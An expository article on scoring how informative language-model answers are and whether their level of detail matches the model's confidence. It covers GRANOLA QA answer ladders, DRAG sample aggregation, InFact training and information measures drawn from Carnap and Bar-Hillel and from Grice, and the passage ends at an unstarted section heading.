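# Measuring how informative a language model's answer is and whether its detail suits the model's confidence

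## What makes an answer informative, and why confidence matters

Most factual questions have several correct answers that differ only in detail. If someone was born on 1 December 1958, "December 1958" and "1958" are also correct answers to the question of when they were born. People who evaluate large language models have to decide how much credit each answer deserves and whether the model had grounds for the detail it gave. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, illustrate the problem with the question "When was Mark Bils born?" They asked ChatGPT 3.5 this question several times in December 2023, and the replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three replies have the right year but the wrong day and month.

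A model in this position can give a full date, give only the year, or say "I don't know". A full date will probably be wrong, since the model's own samples disagree on it, and a reader cannot tell from "22 March 1958" that the year is sound and the rest is a guess. Saying "I don't know", which evaluators call abstention, avoids the error but leaves out the year, which may be all the reader wanted. Giving only the year is an example of coarsening, which means replacing an answer with a less detailed one that it implies, as "22 March 1958" implies "1958". Because a false statement can imply a true one, coarsening can turn a wrong answer into a right one without the model learning anything new.

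Three samples are weak evidence of what a model knows, and ChatGPT 3.5 is an old system, but a newer model shows the same pattern. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, when the film director David Lean died. The model answered 20 April 1991. Lean died on 16 April, and all twenty sampled answers agreed on April 1991. Other cases in the study call for full detail. Nineteen of twenty answers from Ministral 3 3B, a much smaller model, correctly gave the actress Judy Garland's birth date as 10 June 1922, so a rule that cut every answer back to the year would have removed a day that the model got right. Ellinger and Groh picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind is.

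An evaluator therefore needs to know how informative an answer is, meaning how far it narrows down what could be true, and whether the model is confident enough to justify that much detail. The project page *Granularity & Uncertainty in LLM Responses* lists both among its research questions. A well-supported answer can still give too little detail, as "1922" does if the model reliably produces Garland's full birth date when sampled. "22 March 1958" gives more detail than ChatGPT's samples supported. Checking whether an answer is true is a separate task that requires a reference answer. Standard tests usually hold only the most detailed reference, so they can mark "1958" wrong along with the invented dates. To address this, Yona and colleagues proposed GRANOLA QA, a test that accepts correct answers at several levels of detail.

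### Granularity, specificity, length and hedging

"Detail" covers several properties that are easy to mix up in a score. The most important one here is granularity. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the level of abstraction at which language represents entities or events. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" is finer than "Tony Hawk was born in California", since the city lies inside the state. An answer ladder is a list of correct answers to one question, ordered from finest to coarsest, and each step on it is a level. For the question of who wrote the novel *The Golden Gate*, one ladder is "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist", "a novelist".

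Sentence specificity is the amount of descriptive detail in a sentence. Ellinger and colleagues compare "The skateboarder won the competition" with "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record." The second sentence is more specific, but "the skateboarder" and "the competition" are as coarse as before. D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026), in *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, note that replacing "software" with "nginx", the name of a web server program, makes a sentence both finer and more specific, whereas adding when or why to restart nginx only makes it more specific. Similarly, a model asked for a birth date can pad its reply with remarks about the person's career, which makes the sentence more specific without making the date any finer.

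An answer's length is distinct from its specificity and granularity. "Mark Bils was born in 1958" and "The year in which Mark Bils was born was 1958" differ only in word count. Word count does follow specificity to some extent. Ellinger and colleagues report rank correlations with human specificity ratings that range from 0.45 for tweets to 0.68 for Yelp reviews, where 1 would be perfect agreement. How well word count follows granularity depends on what is being compared. When they used it to decide which of two answers on the same ladder was finer, it gave the right order 51.54% of the time, which is about chance. A coarser answer can have more words, as "a Scottish novelist" does compared with "Alistair MacLean" on the ladder for *The Golden Gate*. Word count does better at comparing whole sentences written by models. Ellinger and Groh had two annotators judge which of two such answers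 was finer. On the 162 pairs that the annotators could compare, word count alone reached an agreement of 0.38 with their labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining it with Granuscore, an automatic measure of granularity, raised the agreement to 0.48. Readers seem to care about the detail itself. *When More Words Say Less* (2026), a study of image descriptions, found that specificity ratings predicted which description people preferred, clearly in two of three comparisons and marginally in the third.

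Hedging changes how firmly a speaker commits to a claim, but not the claim itself. "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879" and "Einstein was probably born on 10 March 1879" give the same wrong date (he was born on 14 March). As Ellinger and Groh point out, "probably" does not tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "Einstein was born in 1879" shows that the speaker is committing to the year but not to a month or day.

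### Confidence and calibration

In this field, confidence is the probability a model gives to an answer being correct. Evaluators can't read it from the answer's text, so they estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from the agreement among repeated samples, or by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct.

Each level of an answer ladder has its own confidence. "1 December 1958" cannot be true unless "December 1958" is, and that cannot be true unless "1958" is, so consistent probabilities stay the same or rise as the answer gets coarser. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the day, 20% to the month and 90% to the year. Choosing which of these to give as the answer requires a confidence threshold. When Ellinger and Groh built training examples from birth and death dates, they used the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 sampled answers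 supported, a threshold of 80%. Under that rule, the model in this example should answer with the year.

Such a rule works well only if the confidence values it uses are accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration has to be judged over many answers. One wrong answer at 80% confidence isn't evidence of a problem, but if only 55 out of 100 such answers were right, that would show the model is overconfident. Calibration can also differ between levels of detail. For example, a model may be reliable about years but badly overconfident about days.

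Agreement between samples can also mislead. Ellinger and Groh sampled twenty answers from Gemma 4 31B about the birth of the chemist Harold Urey, and all twenty gave the year as 1898. Measured by agreement, the model's confidence in the year was total, but Urey was born on 29 April 1893. Giving only the year instead of the exact day did not help; the model would have had to say only "the 1890s" to be correct. Sampling measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. Because a model can repeat a false association as consistently as a fact, only a comparison with outside references can expose such errors.

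A model can be well calibrated without giving useful answers. Suppose it answered "the 20th century" whenever it was asked when someone now middle-aged was born. It would always be right, so it could be fully confident and perfectly calibrated, but its users would learn nothing new. An evaluation therefore has to measure how much an answer conveys as well as calibration.

### Information as possibilities ruled out

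The usual starting point for that measure is the work of the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, they produced the first detailed theory of the information in a statement's meaning. They set it out in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report, *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952), followed by a shorter article, *Semantic Information* (Bar-Hillel and Carnap, 1953). They wanted to measure what a sentence asserts, whereas Claude Shannon's earlier theory of communication deliberately left out meaning and measured how rare a message is.

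Their method begins with a list of every state the world could be in, as far as the language in use can describe it. A statement allows some of these states and excludes the others. Give each state a probability, so that all of them sum to 1, and let m(i) be the total probability of the states that statement i allows. The information in the statement is then

inf(i) = −log₂ m(i)

and the unit is the bit. A statement that allows half of the total probability carries one bit, and each further halving adds another. Where all states are equally probable, the formula amounts to the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of states at the start divided by the number left.

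Carnap and Bar-Hillel's running example is a census of three inhabitants, a, b and c, which records whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be in one of four conditions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states. With equal probabilities the formula gives these values:

| Statement | States left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| a is male or a is female | 64 | 0 bits |
| The census did not find one particular combination | 63 | 0.02 bits |
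| a is female | 32 | 1 bit |
| a is male and young, and b is female and young | 4 | 4 bits |
| A full description of all three | 1 | 6 bits |

The logarithm makes the information from independent facts add up. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also considered a simpler measure, 1 − m(i), the share of probability that a statement excludes. Under that measure, a hearer who learns a series of independent yes-or-no facts gets 1/2 from the first, 1/4 from the second and 1/8 from the third. With the logarithm, each fact is worth one bit, wherever it comes in the series.

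How much a statement tells someone also depends on what they already know, so the theory subtracts the information they had before. A hearer who knows that a is male already has one bit, so the four-bit statement in the table adds three. Likewise, "1958" adds nothing for a reader who already knows the year Bils was born. Every score of this kind depends on a reference set, which is the set of possibilities assumed open before the answer arrives, and on how those possibilities are weighted. Equal weights are convenient, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered them suitable only where inductive reasoning is of minor importance, because with equal weights, learning that a is young gives no reason to expect that b is young too.

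By a theorem in the report, a statement that implies another carries at least as much information. Moving to a finer level on an answer ladder never reduces information and never raises confidence, and an evaluator has to score this trade-off. Information and confidence come from different probabilities, though. The m in the formula is the probability of the answer before anyone has looked into the matter, while confidence is the model's probability given what it has learned. Someone who has seen Bils's birth certificate can be certain of a date that started out as one possibility among many thousands.

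The formula has the odd consequence that a contradiction has infinite information, more than any true description of the census has. A contradiction such as "a is male and a is not male" allows no states, so its m is zero. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and wrote that such a sentence "is too informative to be true". They used "information" to mean what a sentence asserts, correct or not, so they counted a false sentence that asserts a great deal as highly informative. Later theorists have avoided the result by making truth part of the definition of information.

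Evaluators rarely see a plain contradiction, but a wrong date raises the same problem. "22 March 1958" and "1 December 1958" each narrow the possibilities to a single day, so with equal weights they carry the same number of bits. Training a model for bits alone would push it to give a full date every time, true or invented, so truth has to be scored separately.

### The trade-off in conversation

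People routinely adjust the detail of their answers to what they know. Yona and colleagues give the example of being asked when someone was born. A parent gives the full date, a person who knows the subject only as a celebrity gives the year or the decade, and a stranger admits to not knowing. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described the rules behind this behavior as maxims that cooperative speakers follow. His maxim of Quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", with a companion rule against giving more information than that. His maxim of Quality is that speakers should try to say what is true, and it includes the rule "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

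The maxims of Quantity and Quality conflict when the hearer wants more detail than the speaker has evidence for. In Grice's example, A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour is not too long. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that A needs more detail, but naming a town would mean guessing. B therefore breaks the maxim of Quantity to respect Quality, and A can infer that B does not know which town C lives in.

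A hearer can thus learn from a coarse answer about the limits of the speaker's knowledge as well as about the world. A infers that B doesn't know the town because A assumes B would have named it if he could. Readers can similarly infer that a language model answering "1958" could not supply the day, but only if the model normally gives the day when it can.

Grice also tied Quantity to the purposes of the conversation, which a count of bits leaves out. "The South of France" rules out the same places whatever the purpose, but it may be enough for deciding whether a detour is feasible and is useless for addressing a letter. Grice did not give the maxims equal weight either. He doubted whether saying too much breaks a rule or merely wastes time, and he observed that a long-winded speaker draws milder criticism than one who says something he believes to be false. An evaluator who penalizes a wrong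 date more than a missing one makes a similar judgment.

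## Ranking correct answers from fine to coarse

Counting bits requires a list of possibilities and a probability for each, and for many questions nobody has either. For example, there is no agreed list of the people who could have written *The Golden Gate*. An evaluator can still rank the correct answers by how specific they are, from "Alistair MacLean" down to "a novelist". The simplest way to score information uses only this ranking. The evaluator builds an answer ladder for each question and gives each level a fixed weight, with the highest weight at the finest level. Earlier tests were cruder and only labeled each answer as informative or not.

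### A yes-or-no label for informative answers

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that tempt people to repeat misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by that standard, so they also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises.

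Evaluators gave each answer one of 12 labels, each with a fixed score. A full answer scored 1, a partial answer 0.7, and a vague remark such as "Voodoo dolls have many uses" 0.2. Lin and colleagues then counted any answer scoring at least 0.5 as informative. Evasive models still did poorly on this coarser measure. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%.

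The label cannot separate two informative answers that differ in detail. For the question "Where is Walt Disney's body?", Lin and colleagues listed several true reference answers, which placed the body in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, in Glendale, California, and in the U.S. They noted that such answers differ in specificity, but they counted a match to any of them the same. An evaluator who judged both "the U.S." and the name of the cemetery informative could not record that the cemetery is more specific. The 12 scores behind the label would not have helped, because they depend more on an answer's form than on its specificity. "The spiciest part of a chili pepper is the seeds" scored 1, while "The seeds" scored 0.9, although both answers are equally specific.

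*Listen to the Layers* (2026), a study of a method for reducing false statements, still uses the label. It has a language model judge whether each TruthfulQA answer is informative, then multiplies the percentages of truthful and informative answers and reports the product as the percentage that are both. This works only if truth and informativeness are independent. In Lin and colleagues' results they were not, since many of the true answers from the GPT-3 model above were refusals and many of its informative answers were false. That model was truthful on 58% of questions and informative on 63%, which multiply to 37%, but evaluators counted only 21% of its answers as both.

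### How GRANOLA QA builds its ladders

GRANOLA QA replaces the single label with an answer ladder. Yona and colleagues started from EntityQuestions, an existing test whose questions come from facts in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. Each fact links two entities by a relation such as "place of birth", and a template turns it into a question with one reference answer. For the question "Where was Alexander Ostuzhev born?", that answer is Voronezh. To add coarser answers, they went through four steps:

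1. They looked up the person or thing in the question and the one in the answer, and took Wikidata's short description of each. Ostuzhev is a "Russian actor (1874-1953)", and Voronezh is the capital of Voronezh Oblast in central Russia.
2. They gave the question, the answer and both descriptions to PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, and asked for a numbered list of answers from finest to coarsest. For Ostuzhev it wrote Voronezh, Voronezh Oblast, Central Russia and Russia.
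3. They instructed the model to stop before it reached trivial answers, meaning ones that anybody could give from the wording of the question alone. "A writer" is trivial if the question asks who wrote a book.
4. They filtered the results. A language model checked whether each description fitted its question, which removed 1,409 questions, and a fixed list deleted leftover trivial answers such as "person" and "university".

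Wikidata may record dozens of properties of an entity, and replacing a person's name with any one of them gives a coarser answer, but not necessarily a useful one. If the question is who translated a play, "an Indian poet" is a useful coarse answer, unlike "someone with size 44 shoes". The short descriptions solve this problem because they usually contain the properties people care about.

The descriptions can also be wrong, because about 30% of the entity names matched more than one Wikidata entry. "Berlin", for example, is the German capital, but also a place in Ohio and a town in Massachusetts. Yona and colleagues took the entry with the lowest ID, which tends to be the famous one. They relied on the filter in the fourth step to remove mismatches, such as a description of the Hollywood neighborhood attached to a question about the author of a book called *Hollywood*.

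The dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions across 16 relations, with an average of 2.9 answers per question. About 60% of the questions have answers at three levels of detail, 20% at two and 15% at four or more. The relations cover places (birth, death, education, headquarters), people (spouse, child, author, founder) and companies (owner, manufacturer, music label). No relation has a date as its answer, although dates are the paper's leading example, so the results don't directly show whether models invent days and months. In a small sample checked by hand, every added answer was factually correct, but some were out of order or trivial.

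### Matching an answer to a level

Scoring takes two steps. The evaluator first looks for the finest level i on the ladder that matches the model's answer. If any level matches, the answer counts as accurate. Its informativeness is then

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

and an answer that matches no level scores 0. The finest level always has a weight of 1, and λ sets how fast the weight falls from one level to the next. Yona and colleagues illustrate the formula with λ at 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

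| Level | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

For the question of where the actress Leslie Ash was born, the ladder is Clapham, London, England. With λ at 0.3, "Clapham" scores 1, "London" 0.74 and "England" 0.55. "Manchester" scores 0, although it implies the correct answer "England".

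λ determines when a coarser answer has a higher expected score. The expected score is the answer's weight times the probability that it is correct, so moving one level coarser raises it only if the probability increases by a factor of more than e^λ, which is 1.11 for λ = 0.1, 1.35 for λ = 0.3 and 2.72 for λ = 1. Suppose a model is 90% confident of a country, and the city is one level finer. With λ = 0.3, naming the city scores higher on average only if the model is more than 67% confident of it. With λ = 1, 35% confidence is enough, so a model that maximizes its expected score would name a city that it expects to get wrong about two times in three. A high λ therefore rewards the unsupported detail that the ladder was meant to discourage.

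Yona and colleagues compare answers by F1, a measure of word overlap that ignores articles and punctuation. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An answer matches a level if its F1 with any reference answer at that level exceeds a threshold.

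Word overlap is a poor measure of granularity. Yona and colleagues list a match between the model's answer "London" and the reference "London Borough of Sutton". Precision is 1 and recall is 1/4, so F1 is 0.40. The answer gets credit for the borough's level, although London is much larger than the borough. A threshold low enough to accept this pair would also accept some false answers. "An English novelist" shares one of two words with "a Scottish novelist", for an F1 of 0.50, so it would match the second level of the ladder for *The Golden Gate* even though the nationality is wrong.

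In a test by Yona and colleagues, BLEURT, a trained model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, barely distinguished correct coarse answers from wrong ones. A measure like this could replace ladders if it gave partial credit to related answers, such as "London" when the reference is "Clapham", because it would need no extra reference answers. The test compared PaLM 2-L's answers with the single original reference. Answers that matched the reference had a mean score of 0.83, answers that were correct only at a coarser level scored 0.28, and answers that matched no level scored 0.26.

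### DRAG: combining several samples into one answer

Ladders give credit for coarse answers, but models rarely produce them unprompted. Yona and colleagues therefore proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG, which changes how a model answers without retraining it. The method samples several answers to the same question, at a setting that lets them vary. It then passes them to a language model, instructing it to return the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "IDK" (I don't know) if they have nothing meaningful in common. In one example from the instruction, the sampled answers for someone's birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, and the correct output is "Germany".

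A majority vote over the same samples would return "Hamburg", which half of them contradict. DRAG can return an answer that no sample contained, which majority voting cannot do. How coarse that answer is depends on the number of samples and how much they vary. With one sample, DRAG reduces to ordinary answering. With more samples, a stray one is more likely to force a coarser answer, because the model is instructed to be consistent with every sample. Ellinger and Groh required support from 16 of 20 samples for their training examples, which allows for a few strays.

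Yona and colleagues tested two 2023 models, PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L. Under ordinary decoding, accuracy rose by only about 5 points when they accepted every level of the ladder instead of the original reference alone, because the models kept naming specific places and people and were often wrong at every level. With DRAG, the difference was nearly 20 points, so most of the gain came from changing the answers.

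The breakdown by level for PaLM 2-M shows where those gains came from. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, 50% of the answers were wrong, 43% matched the finest level and about 5% matched a coarser one. A prompt that allowed "IDK" as an answer cut the errors to 37%, but the model answered "IDK" to 20% of the questions, and correct answers at the finest level fell to 37%. With DRAG, 35% of the answers were wrong, 7% were "IDK", 38% matched the finest level, 12% the second and 8% a level below that. DRAG removed about as many errors as the "IDK" prompt and left far fewer questions unanswered. Some detail was still lost, as correct answers at the finest level fell by 5 points compared with greedy decoding.

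Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on λ. Yona and colleagues report that DRAG improved both accuracy and informativeness over standard decoding. Using the weights in the table above and the shares for PaLM 2-M, DRAG's average informativeness is about 0.51 when λ is 0.3, compared with 0.47 for greedy decoding. When λ is 1, DRAG scores lower than greedy decoding, at about 0.43 compared with 0.45. Because the choice of λ can reverse the ranking even when the answers stay the same, an evaluator who calculates informativeness from rank weights should report results for more than one value of λ.

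Yona and colleagues also sorted the questions by the popularity of their subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. With DRAG, PaLM 2-L's accuracy against the original references fell steeply as the subjects became more obscure, but its accuracy against the full ladders of answers leveled off. With greedy decoding, it did not level off. They concluded that models know something about very rare entities, but only at a coarser level.

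Guessing is another possible explanation, as the paper notes. A model that has never come across a person with a Russian-sounding name can guess that they were born in Russia and will often be right, but it has little chance of guessing the city. Coarse answers are easier to guess for any subject, and for obscure subjects guessing may be all the model can do. The plateau shows that coarse answers stay accurate for rare entities, but not how much of that accuracy comes from stored facts about them.

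The PaLM 2 models are now several generations old. In 2026, Ellinger and Groh retested DRAG on four open models, with 20 samples per question, by asking when and where famous people were born and died. They scored the answers with a measure that rewards correct information and penalizes errors. DRAG scored higher than the same model without it in six of eight combinations of model and question type. For Qwen3.5-9B, it raised accuracy on dates from 61% to 71% and on places from 40% to 54%. The combining step failed in some cases. The smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, sometimes repeated parts of the instruction instead of merging the samples, and its accuracy on dates fell from 14% to 9%. DRAG also needs many samples for every answer, so it takes much more compute than ordinary decoding.

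### InFact: training models to climb the ladder

DRAG moves answers down the ladder to avoid errors, whereas *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) uses ladders to train models to give finer answers. The researchers worried that a model asked where Barack Obama was born might reply "United States" although it could name Honolulu or even the hospital. *InFact* suggests that the model gives the less detailed answer because "Obama" and "United States" occur together so often in training text.

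InFact's ladders have the same form as those in GRANOLA QA, with level 1 as the most informative, but the weights decrease by a different formula. A correct answer at level j scores 1/√j, which gives 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50 for the first four levels. The training reward also subtracts a point for a wrong answer. On short ladders, these weights are close to the exponential weights with λ at 0.3, but the two diverge at coarser levels. At level 9, InFact's formula gives 0.33 and the exponential formula gives 0.09.

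The slower decline matters because Cohen and colleagues extended ladders to questions that ask for a list. They took 1,000 questions each from GRANOLA QA and two sets of list questions, QAMPARI and RoMQA. One list question asks where the newspapers once owned by Voice Media Group are published, and the full answer is Houston, Dallas, Palm Beach, Phoenix and Denver. Any single city is at the bottom of the ladder, followed by pairs of cities, then larger groups, with the full list at the top. This counts as coarsening because the full list implies every shorter one, but the shorter answers are coarser because they leave cities out, not because they use broader terms.

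List questions have long ladders. The 3,000 training questions average 8.9 levels and GRANOLA-EQ ladders average 2.9, so the list questions must average about 12. On a 12-level ladder, a model that names one correct item gets a reward of 0.29, and naming a second adds only 0.01. Adding the last missing item raises the reward from 0.71 to 1. The formula gives a model much more incentive to complete a nearly full list than to extend a short one, which seems a poor fit for readers who would find three or four correct names useful.

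Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question, and its answer determines what it learns next. If the answer is correct but not at the top of the ladder, the model trains on an answer one level finer. If it is wrong, the model trains on a reply such as "I don't know". In the second stage, the model learns to prefer answers with higher rewards. Cohen and colleagues then measured informativeness on GRANOLA QA's test questions with GRANOLA's own metric, so the 1/√j weights affected the training but not these scores (shown here on a scale from 0 to 100):

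| Model | Before training | Trained on finest answers only | Full InFact training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 | 61.3 | 64.1 |

The middle column gives the scores of models trained only on the most informative reference answers, which shows how much of the gain required the ladders. This simpler training accounts for less than half of Llama-3.1-8B's 10.8-point improvement. For Mistral-7B, it accounts for 7.4 of 10.2 points, so the ladders added less than 3.

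These figures don't show that correct answers became finer. A wrong answer scores 0, so average informativeness rises whenever a model gets more questions right, even if its correct answers keep the same level of detail. Accuracy on the same questions rose by 13.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.6 for Mistral-7B, more than informativeness did. A breakdown by level, like the one for DRAG, would separate gains in accuracy from gains in detail. The list questions give clearer evidence. On QAMPARI, Llama-3.1-8B gave more complete lists without adding a larger share of wrong items. Its recall, the share of the correct items that it named, rose from 8.9% to 17.4%, while its precision barely changed, from 22.4% to 22.7%.

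Cohen and colleagues examined 200 mistakes made by a model trained on rank. The original model had also been wrong in 84% of the cases, but in 13% the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's. They suspect that, as a side effect of the training, the model had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness. The list ladders may have encouraged this, because a finer answer on them is always longer.

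### Why one step is not a unit of information

Rank weights treat every step on every ladder as equal. Moving from "1 December 1958" to "December 1958" leaves 31 possible days, while moving from "Alistair MacLean" to "a Scottish novelist" leaves every Scottish novelist, yet both coarser answers are at level 2 and score 0.74 with λ at 0.3. The next step on the date ladder, from the month to the year, multiplies the number of possible days by about 12, and it lowers the score by the same fraction as the step from a city to a country on a ladder with no level in between.

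Whoever builds a ladder decides which intermediate answers to include. In InFact's examples, Obama's birthplace goes from "Honolulu, Hawaii, United States" to "United States" in one step. The ladder for the baseball player Luke Prokopec goes from town to country in three steps, from Blackwood to Caerphilly County Borough to Wales to the United Kingdom. With λ at 0.3, one step multiplies the score by 0.74 and three steps by 0.41.

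Adding a level also lowers the score of every coarser answer. Yona and colleagues give an example in GRANOLA-EQ, though they mention it for another reason. For the question of where Marcel Gaumont died, the reference answer was Paris, which Wikidata describes only as the capital of France. PaLM 2-L added the region, Île-de-France, from its training, so the ranked answers became Paris, Île-de-France, France. With λ at 0.3, a model that answers "France" scores 0.55. If PaLM 2-L had used only the description, the same answer would have scored 0.74.

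When Ellinger and colleagues used the ladders to train Granuscore, "England" appeared 487 times in their cleaned copy of GRANOLA-EQ. They rescaled every ladder to run from 1 to 4, so a three-level ladder has the values 1, 2.5 and 4, but "England" still fell on five different values. Rescaling gives the ends of every ladder the same values, but the values in between still depend on how many levels the ladder has. Their counts imply that "England" was the second answer on at least 127 ladders and the third on at least 160, so in GRANOLA's metric it would score 0.74 on the first group and 0.55 on the second.

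Some of this variation is defensible. If the finest answer to one question is a village and the finest answer to another is a region, "England" falls further short in the first case, and an evaluator may want the score to reflect that. Rank does so only if the steps between levels are comparable, which GRANOLA-EQ does not ensure, because PaLM 2-L set the number of levels for each question. Rank can still show that one answer to a question is finer than another, even where nobody can count the possibilities, as with authors and spouses. Averages over many questions are less reliable, because they add up steps of unknown and unequal size.

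The range of possibilities that a date or place leaves open can be measured, so Ellinger and Groh dropped rank weights. They scored a date by the length of time it covers and a place by the number of cities it could refer to.

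## Counting the possibilities an answer rules out

A year contains 365 days and a century about 36,500, so an evaluator can compare the two without first deciding how many levels lie between them. Ellinger and Groh build a score from three such sizes. The prior is the size of the reference set, the remaining size is what the answer leaves open, and the finest size is what the most detailed answer would leave. If all possibilities are equally likely, an answer carries log₂(prior / remaining) bits, as in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census, and the most detailed answer carries log₂(prior / finest) bits. Dividing the first number by the second gives the normalized gain:

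gain = log(prior / remaining) / log(prior / finest)

The gain is 0 for an answer that rules out nothing and 1 for an answer at the finest level. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the gain, because changing it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number.

### Dates and places

For dates, Ellinger and Groh chose a prior of 1,000 years and a finest size of one day, or 1/365 of a year. A full date therefore carries log₂(365,000) = 18.48 bits. "1958" leaves one year out of 1,000 and carries log₂(1,000) = 9.97 bits, so its gain is 9.97 / 18.48 = 0.539. The same calculation gives the other levels:

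| Answer | Time left open | Bits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 100 years | 3.32 | 0.180 |
| Early, middle or late part of a century | 33 years | 4.91 | 0.266 |
| Decade | 10 years | 6.64 | 0.360 |
| Early, middle or late part of a decade | 3.3 years | 8.23 | 0.445 |
| Year | 1 year | 9.97 | 0.539 |
| Early, middle or late part of a year | 4 months | 11.55 | 0.625 |
| Season | 3 months | 11.97 | 0.648 |
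| Month | 1 month | 13.55 | 0.733 |
| Day | 1 day | 18.48 | 1.000 |

With λ at 0.3, GRANOLA's rank weights for a day, month, year, decade and century are 1, 0.74, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.30. The first three are very close to the gains, but the century's rank weight is well above its gain of 0.180. The close match is a coincidence, since adding seasons between months and years would lower the year's rank weight to 0.41 but leave its gain at 0.539.

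The finest size is one day for every date question, even those about ancient figures for whom Wikidata records only a year. The best possible answer about such a person has a gain of 0.539.

Places need a different count because they can't be measured by length. Ellinger and Groh used the 1,092 cities in their dataset of 1,640 prominent people as the prior and a single city as the finest size. They counted the cities in each continent, country and region, then took the geometric mean of the counts at each level. The geometric mean is suitable because its logarithm is the average of the counts' logarithms, so using it is equivalent to averaging bits.

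| Answer | Cities left open | Bits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 306.81 | 1.83 | 0.181 |
| Country | 32.00 | 5.09 | 0.505 |
| Region | 4.18 | 8.03 | 0.796 |
| City | 1 | 10.09 | 1.000 |

Because of this averaging, every country has the same gain of 0.505, from Luxembourg to the United States. The place scores are therefore still weights attached to levels, as in GRANOLA QA, but these weights come from counts. The averages also seem to favor places with many cities. The 1,092 cities average 182 per continent across the six inhabited continents, and a geometric mean that weighted the continents equally could not exceed 182.

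Before scoring an answer, the evaluator has to work out which level it is on. Ellinger and Groh used fixed rules to read dates, and a manual check of 25 answers found no mistakes. For places, a small language model extracted the names and a program looked them up in Wikidata. In one check of 25 answers, both steps were correct for 21. Their system cannot score an answer such as "either Paris or Lyon", although the formula would give it a gain of 0.901 because it leaves two of 1,092 possible cities.

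### Counting the entities that fit a claim

Many facts, unlike dates and places, don't fit a scale of fixed units such as day, month and year. "Frida Kahlo was a Mexican painter" doesn't fit one, though it does narrow down who Kahlo was. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific*, handle such claims by counting entities. They remove the subject from the claim, leaving a condition such as "was a Mexican painter", and ask how many entities of the same type satisfy it.

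Their derivation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If every member of a set is equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of members. Before the claim, the uncertainty is log|all entities|, and afterwards it is log|compatible entities|. The information in the claim is the share of the original uncertainty that it removes:

information = 1 − log|compatible entities| / log|all entities|

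Goren and colleagues use the claim "Alan Turing was born in London" as an example. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The claim therefore reduces the uncertainty from 23.56 bits to 14.31, so it carries 9.25 bits, or about 0.39 of the original uncertainty. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and carries 6.51 bits, or about 0.28. "Turing is a person" fits everyone on the list and carries no information.

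The entity-count measure has the same form as the normalized gain. If there are N entities at the start and n left, and the finest answer leaves exactly one, the normalized gain is log(N / n) / log(N / 1). The numerator is log N − log n and the denominator is log N, so the fraction equals 1 − log n / log N, which is the entity-count measure. The formula also works for dates if the evaluator counts days. With 365,000 days at the start and 365 left, 1 − log 365 / log 365,000 is 0.539, the same value as in the table for a year.

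The two scores can still differ for the same answer, because they count different things. As a birthplace, "London" has a gain of 1 in Ellinger and Groh's score, since it settles which city it was. It scores 0.39 by Goren and colleagues' count, since 20,313 people still fit. Every year has a gain of 0.539 when the evaluator measures time. When the evaluator counts people, a birth year in the twelfth century is more informative than one in the twentieth, because Wikidata lists far fewer people born in the earlier year.

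To get the counts, Goren and colleagues have a language model turn each claim into two questions. For Kahlo these are "How many people are there?" and "How many people are Mexican painters?" They instruct the model to keep the broad category general, using "people" even when the subject is a famous scientist. A narrower category would shrink the starting set and change the score. A second program, SPINACH, translates both questions into Wikidata queries and runs them.

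The method gives odd results when the count is very low. "Paris is the capital of France" fits only one city, so it gets the maximum score of 1, although most readers already know it. If a query finds no match, the score is infinite, as it is for a contradiction in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory. But with this method, a true claim can also get an infinite score if Wikidata lacks the relevant record.

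### An earlier version in image recognition

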